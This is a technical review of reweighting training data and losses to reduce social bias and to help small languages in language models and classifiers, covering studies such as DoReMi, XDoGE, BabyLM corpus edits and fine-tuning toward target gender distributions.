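Weighting affected confidence more consistently, making the model's predicted probabilities less reliable for all eight groups that Surana examined. Before weighting, no harmless comment mentioning white people received a toxicity probability above 99%, but afterwards 3.8% did. The score for one of these, a comment comparing how often police shoot white and Black people, rose from 0.68 to 0.99. Yet for every group, the weighted model was better at ranking harmless comments that mention the group below toxic comments that mention none, so a developer who checked only the ranking would see an improvement.

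The BERT experiment by Mozafari and colleagues cannot show whether errors moved between groups, because its test tweets had no labels for abuse.

Surana assigned each comment only to the first identity it mentioned, so the results do not cover intersecting groups, such as Black women. Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, studied such groups with a different remedy, which limits how far a group's recall may differ from overall recall. They trained a small recurrent network to detect hate speech in tweets and compared recall across 80 groups defined by the tweet writers' gender, age, location and race. Limits on single attributes cut the average difference from 0.102 to 0.031, but left one group with a difference of 0.274. Limits on every combination of attributes gave a higher average, 0.047, but a lower maximum, 0.150. In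 a second task, which used BERT to tell nurses from surgeons, limits on single attributes gave both a lower average and a lower maximum.

Reducing one type of stereotype in models that generate text can also worsen scores for others. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) targeted one type at a time in ten models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They edited the model, changed its activations, or added instructions to the prompt, but did not test reweighting. The StereoSet score for the targeted type improved significantly in 20.6% of cases, while scores for other types worsened significantly in 31.5%. This score combines stereotyping with the ability to recognize sensible continuations, so some of the damage was to language skill rather than fairness.

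### Which groups to check

The simulation is strong evidence that weights can cause these shifts, because the paired models differed only in their weights. But its numbers do not apply directly to text classifiers. Group membership in the simulation was a separate input unrelated to the others, whereas a text classifier infers it from words that may also be evidence about the label. The simulated logistic regression was also far more accurate than many clinical models, with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with about 0.6 for Wong and colleagues' models. Records from a single hospital contain realistic links between attributes, but their labels may be wrong, their smallest groups give unstable results, and other hospitals have different patients.

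Before reweighting, developers can compare the groups' sizes and recorded prevalence to anticipate which way the model's predictions for each group will move. They also need outside evidence about whether the records are equally complete for every group.

After reweighting, it is most useful to compare each group's miss rate and false positive rate with those of the unweighted model. In *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023) propose a "do no harm" test, which requires the gap to shrink without worse results for the group that was already behind. In their occupation experiment, a method that did not use reweighting cut the average gap from 15.7 to 12.0 points but failed the test because it lowered recall from 80.6% to 73.4% for women and from 78.7% to 71.4% for men.

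The comparison should include attributes the weights did not target and, where there are enough examples, combinations of attributes. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) illustrates why combinations matter. In its test of gender bias, specifying a person's race as white lowered Claude 3.5's F1 score by 0.118, while specifying it as Black raised the score by 0.170. For small groups, developers should report the number of examples and repeat the training with several random seeds.

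Ionescu and colleagues suggest setting a separate decision threshold for each group if the aim is equal miss rates, but they did not test this. It may not work for every model. When Surana tried separate thresholds on the unweighted classifier, the error gap for comments mentioning white people barely changed, and the gap for comments mentioning Muslims grew from 9.3 to 11.2 points.

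## Weighting the pretraining data

Besides reweighting labelled examples after a model has learned the language, developers can change how much each kind of text counts during pretraining. Rare patterns add little to the average loss, so models learn them late, and an obvious response is to give more weight to the text that contains them. Most research on this approach aims to improve general ability or performance in small languages, and only a few experiments measure social bias.

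### How domain reweighting works

A pretraining corpus usually combines several sources, called domains, such as web pages, Wikipedia and computer code. Developers have to choose each domain's share, often by intuition. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, automated the choice. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small model, called the reference model, on the original mix of domains.
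2. Train a second small model, the proxy, and keep raising the weight of the domains that it predicts much worse than the reference model does.
3. Average these weights over the proxy's training run, use them as sampling shares for a new mix, and train the large model on that mix in the ordinary way.

The comparison with the reference model is essential. A method that simply favoured the domains with the highest loss would favour noisy text that no model can predict, as Xie (2023) explains in a blog post with the same title. DoReMi therefore uses the excess loss of each domain *i*,

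λᵢ = average of max(proxy's loss − reference model's loss, 0) over the domain's tokens.

The excess loss is high when the reference model has learned the text but the proxy has not. It is low when the text is unpredictable or the proxy already predicts it well. After each batch, the method multiplies each domain's weight by e^(λᵢ), where λᵢ is the domain's excess loss, and rescales the weights to add up to 1, with a tiny minimum for each domain. For example, if three domains each have a weight of one third and excess losses of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, one update changes their weights to 42.6%, 31.6% and 25.8%.

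Xie and colleagues tested the method on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 domains. They used two small models, each with 280 million parameters, to choose the proportions of the domains for training a model with 8 billion. The new mix raised the large model's average accuracy on five tasks by 6.5 percentage points. The model matched the final accuracy of ordinary training after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one.

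### Which sources gain weight

The new shares do not simply favour whatever was scarce.

| Domain | Original share | DoReMi share |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages (Pile-CC) | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Philosophy papers | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| English Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Court opinions and other legal text | 3.9% | 0.4% |
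| Medical papers (PubMed Central) | 10.7% | 0.5% |

All eight domains with an original share below 1% gained share, perhaps partly because the procedure starts every domain at 1/22, or 4.5%. But general web pages gained far more, and medical papers lost almost all their share.

The large model nevertheless predicted new text from all 22 domains better than before. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable domains need few examples, that very unpredictable ones benefit little from more, and that extra training on the domains in between also improves predictions in the others.

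The best mix of pretraining data is uncertain. A proxy with 1 billion weights favoured a different collection of web pages and led to a worse large model than the smaller proxy did. *DoReMi* has many successors, and *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) compares several of them using a proxy with 1 million weights. However, *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that a mix chosen with small models may not suit large ones.

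The proxy model multiplies each domain's loss by a weight, whereas the final model sees some domains more often. When both had 1 billion parameters, the proxy did worse than an ordinarily trained model on all 22 domains, while the final model did better on 19. Xie and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from the difference between weighting the loss and sampling the data.

They also suggest that this kind of training could make models fairer to minorities, but they did not test whether it does. Their domains are sources of text, not groups of people. Raising the share of web pages also raises the share of any stereotypes in them.

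### More weight for small languages

Languages with little text are a more direct test of whether reweighting helps where data are scarce. *XDoGE* (Lacunza, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues, 2025) covers English, Spanish, Portuguese, Catalan, Basque and Galician. Its first corpus had about 333 billion tokens of English and 0.2 billion of Galician.

XDoGE does not look for the languages that a model has learned worst. It gives more weight to text that also helps the model with other text. For each source *i*, such as Galician Wikipedia, a small proxy calculates

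*W*ᵢ = ⟨*g*ᵢ, Σⱼ *g*ⱼ⟩,

where *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the loss on that source, which determines how training on it would change the model. *W*ᵢ is positive if a small training step on source *i* would also reduce the total loss on all sources. The method multiplies the source's share by a number that grows exponentially with *W*ᵢ, then rescales the shares.

The team set a minimum share of 2% for each source. Without it, some languages soon fell to almost zero and could not recover because the proxy trained on too little of their data, while Basque, which is unrelated to the other five, took up to half of the total. With the minimum, every language received roughly 14% to 22% in the main set of proxy runs. In one run, Galician rose to 13% from a natural share that Lacunza and colleagues put at 0.19%, while English fell from 44.65% to 20%.

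The team then trained models with about 250, 500 and 900 million parameters from scratch. The better of two sets of XDoGE weights changed average accuracy by +0.95, +0.30 and −0.39 percentage points, respectively, compared with giving all six languages equal shares. This comparison provides little evidence about whether small languages need more weight, because equal shares already give them far more than their natural share.

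Continuing the pretraining of two existing models worked more consistently. The table shows accuracy on a set of tests for the six languages. "Natural" means in proportion to the available text.

| Language | 2B model, before | 2B, equal shares | 2B, XDoGE | 7B model, before | 7B, natural shares | 7B, XDoGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46.5% | 45.5% | 45.7% | 52.2% | 53.1% | 52.1% |
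| Spanish | 50.2% | 50.1% | 50.9% | 46.8% | 48.7% | 50.5% |
| Portuguese | 53.3% | 52.9% | 52.2% | 48.9% | 54.0% | 52.9% |
| Catalan | 51.7% | 51.8% | 52.7% | 53.8% | 53.4% | 54.8% |
| Basque | 38.5% | 39.4% | 40.0% | 39.8% | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Galician | 29.5% | 29.7% | 29.7% | 34.3% | 34.6% | 34.3% |
| Average | 44.95% | 44.89% | 45.19% | 45.95% | 47.48% | 47.67% |

In the 2B model, the average gain of 0.3 points over equal shares was statistically significant. The comparison with natural shares in the 7B model is more relevant to scarcity, but the average gain there was only 0.2 points. Spanish, which has plenty of text, gained the most, while Galician, the scarcest language, did slightly worse.

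Related languages may explain part of this pattern. When Lacunza and colleagues trained the 500-million-parameter model with slightly different shares, its accuracy in Portuguese was almost ten points lower. They suspect this happened because Spanish and Galician were given smaller shares at the same time. Misra and Mahowald found something similar within English, where common constructions helped a model learn a rare one. Lacunza and colleagues doubt that changing the shares alone can improve accuracy in every language at once.

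### The cost of repeating scarce text

Increasing a language's share of the training data means repeating its text. The models trained from scratch processed about 600 billion tokens. At a share of 16%, 96 billion of these would be Galician, but the corpus contained only 0.21 billion Galician tokens. The models therefore trained on the same Galician text up to 450 times.

Repeating the same text eventually harms performance. During continued pretraining of the 2B model, performance in most languages fell markedly after 40,000 to 60,000 steps when the languages had equal shares. With XDoGE's shares, the decline was slight and came later, after 60,000 to 80,000 steps. The proxy model's training run is too short to use up the available text, so it cannot reveal this problem.

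Weighting could also have less effect on text repeated hundreds of times in pretraining, because the model may memorize it. In fine-tuning, the effect of instance weights fades when a network can fit every training example. In ordinary pretraining, most text appears only once or a few times and the model cannot memorize it all, so the weights should keep their effect.

In 2026, researchers at a data-curation company measured the trade-off more closely, though for specialist knowledge rather than social bias. They used three datasets of about 300 million tokens each, covering chemistry, symbolic music and mathematical proofs. Developers normally save such data for fine-tuning. The researchers also mixed it into the pretraining data, where it made up as much as 5% of the text, and then fine-tuned on it.

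After 200 billion tokens of pretraining, early mixing lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's final loss on new specialist text by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. It also let the model reach the same loss on music with 1.75 times less pretraining. On proofs, the model did better than a 3-billion-parameter model that saw the proofs only in fine-tuning.

The benefit depended on how often the specialist text was repeated. In fine-tuning, the loss on new specialist text began to rise after about five passes through the data. In pretraining, the surrounding general text slows memorization, and a 5% share of specialist text still helped after 33 passes. But a 10% share of music began to cause overfitting after 50 to 70 billion tokens, or roughly 17 to 23 passes.

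Smaller collections must be repeated more often to make up the same share of the pretraining data. With 3 million tokens, even a 0.1% share of a 200-billion-token run means 67 passes over the collection, and mixing it in early could make the final model worse. With 30 million tokens, adding the data only in the last tenth of pretraining worked better than adding it from the start. If these results carry over to text by or about a small group, repeating that text from the start could do more harm than good.

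### Changing the corpus of a BabyLM

Researchers who study social bias directly have to pretrain a model for every remedy they test, which takes more than 500 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) for a BERT-type model. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) cut this to about 30 GPU-hours by using a BabyLM, a model trained on about 100 million words, roughly the number a person encounters by age 13.

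They first checked whether the small model could stand in for BERT. They applied six existing debiasing methods to both models after pretraining, some in separate versions for gender and race, and compared the changes in bias and language ability. The correlation between the two models was 0.981. This somewhat overstates their agreement, because the statistic is calculated from the combination of the two measures that correlates best. With so few methods, even unrelated numbers would usually give a value above 0.5. Still, 0.981 is high, and the two models mostly changed in the same direction.

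The team then altered the corpus and trained the small model again. They measured bias as the average of the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores.

| Change to the corpus | Effect on bias | Effect on language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Add a gender-swapped copy of every gendered sentence | Clearly lower | Slower learning, but close to normal by the end |
| Duplicate the same number of random sentences | Slightly lower | About the same loss as with swapped copies |
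| Remove toxic sentences (3.4% of the corpus) | Considerably lower | Slightly worse |
| Remove the same number of harmless sentences | Fell less than with toxic ones removed | About the same loss |
| Rewrite toxic sentences with Llama 3.3 70B | Slightly lower | Slightly better |
| Randomly change the gender or race of people in the text | Lower than with gender-swapped copies | Slightly better |

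Trhlik and colleagues show the size of these effects in graphs, without percentages. The most valuable part of the study is its controls, which indicate that bias fell because the genders were balanced and toxic text was removed, not because the amount of text changed. Four training runs with different random seeds gave similar results for the gender-swapped corpus.

None of these experiments tested graded instance weights, although removing a sentence amounts to giving it a weight of zero. They also measured only the model's preferences between sentences, not decisions about people. The team recommends BabyLMs for finding promising methods but says that the results must be confirmed on larger models.

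### Training towards a chosen gender distribution

Another approach is to change the loss. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (Shrestha and Srinivasan, 2025) fine-tunes existing models toward a chosen split between men and women for each of 225 occupations. Its results are therefore evidence about what developers can do after pretraining.

The researchers used sentences such as "This woman works as a plumber" to estimate the gender split that a model associates with an occupation. They then measured its distance from the target split with

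*D* = ½ Σ *p*(target) · ln[ *p*(target) / *p*(model) ],

where the sum covers both genders. In US labour statistics, 92% of dental assistants are women. If a model's split is 70% women and 30% men, *D* is ½[0.92 ln(0.92/0.70) + 0.08 ln(0.08/0.30)], or about 0.07. If the splits match, it is zero.

Shrestha and Srinivasan tried two targets, an equal split and the actual US split. For the US target, they also tested a weighted loss that groups occupations as male-dominated, female-dominated or balanced, and divides each group's loss by its own recent average. This keeps the group with the largest errors from dominating training, whereas DoReMi raises the weight of domains that lag behind. The loss also includes a term for ordinary word prediction.

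In each cell below, the first figure is the reduction in bias on occupations and sentence patterns that the researchers kept out of training. The second is the rise in language-modelling loss across three test texts.

| Target and loss | DistilBERT | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, unweighted | 99.6%; 5.9–8.0% | 99.5%; 2.3–4.7% | 99.4%; 11.5–14.5% |
| US split, unweighted | 63.9%; 5.0–6.9% | 64.9%; 4.2–6.6% | 60.6%; 11.4–14.9% |
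| US split, weighted, with word prediction | 59.8%; 4.7–6.9% | 66.9%; 6.5–10.0% | 64.6%; 21.4–27.8% |

The weights did little to improve the overall result, and BERT-large's language modelling worsened almost twice as much with them, but they spread the improvement more evenly. In BERT-base, the unweighted loss increased bias for female-dominated occupations by 10.3%, while the weighted loss with a word-prediction term reduced it by 2.3%. Without that term, the weighted loss raised language-modelling loss by 12% to 56%.

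In Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights, weighted training towards the US split reduced bias by 54% and 57%. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose by only 1.3% to 6.1%. These reductions are harder to interpret because both models appeared almost perfectly balanced between men and women in every group of occupations before the weighted training, although Sivakumar and colleagues found clear occupation biases in Llama 3. The models probably appeared balanced because the Llama measure uses the loss on the whole sentence, in which the gendered word is only one of several.

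Choosing a target also involves a value judgment. A model trained towards the US split may describe the workforce more accurately, but it also reproduces the inequalities behind those figures, as the researchers acknowledge. Their targets cover only two genders and one country.

### The case for treating bias in pretraining

The BabyLM results support the claim that changing the corpus can reduce a model's preference for stereotypes, but not the stronger claim by Yahia and colleagues that effective debiasing requires changes during pretraining. Choosing a different general mix of data is not enough, since Yahia and colleagues found largely the same bias profile across 25 pretraining recipes.

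Shrestha and Srinivasan found that fine-tuning alone almost eliminated one narrow kind of bias in BERT, which is evidence against the stronger claim. *RobustDebias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) also uses fine-tuning, because pretraining is costly. It continues BERT's word-prediction training with a loss that concentrates on the kinds of demographic text the model predicts worst, and reports a significant reduction in bias with little effect on performance.

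To show that early treatment is better, researchers would have to apply the same remedy during pretraining in one copy of a model and after pretraining in another. They would then fine-tune both copies on the same task and compare how each copy's decisions differ between groups. The experiments with music, chemistry and proofs had a similar design and favoured early training, but they tested learning more about a subject, which is different from unlearning a stereotype. The RoBERTa experiments by Steed and colleagues are a reason for caution, because large changes to the pretrained model often had little effect on the final classifier's bias.

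Adjusting the data mix adds little compute for a company that is about to pretrain a model anyway, as the 8% for DoReMi's small models suggests. A hospital or website that starts from a finished model would have to pay for a new pretraining run to change the mix.
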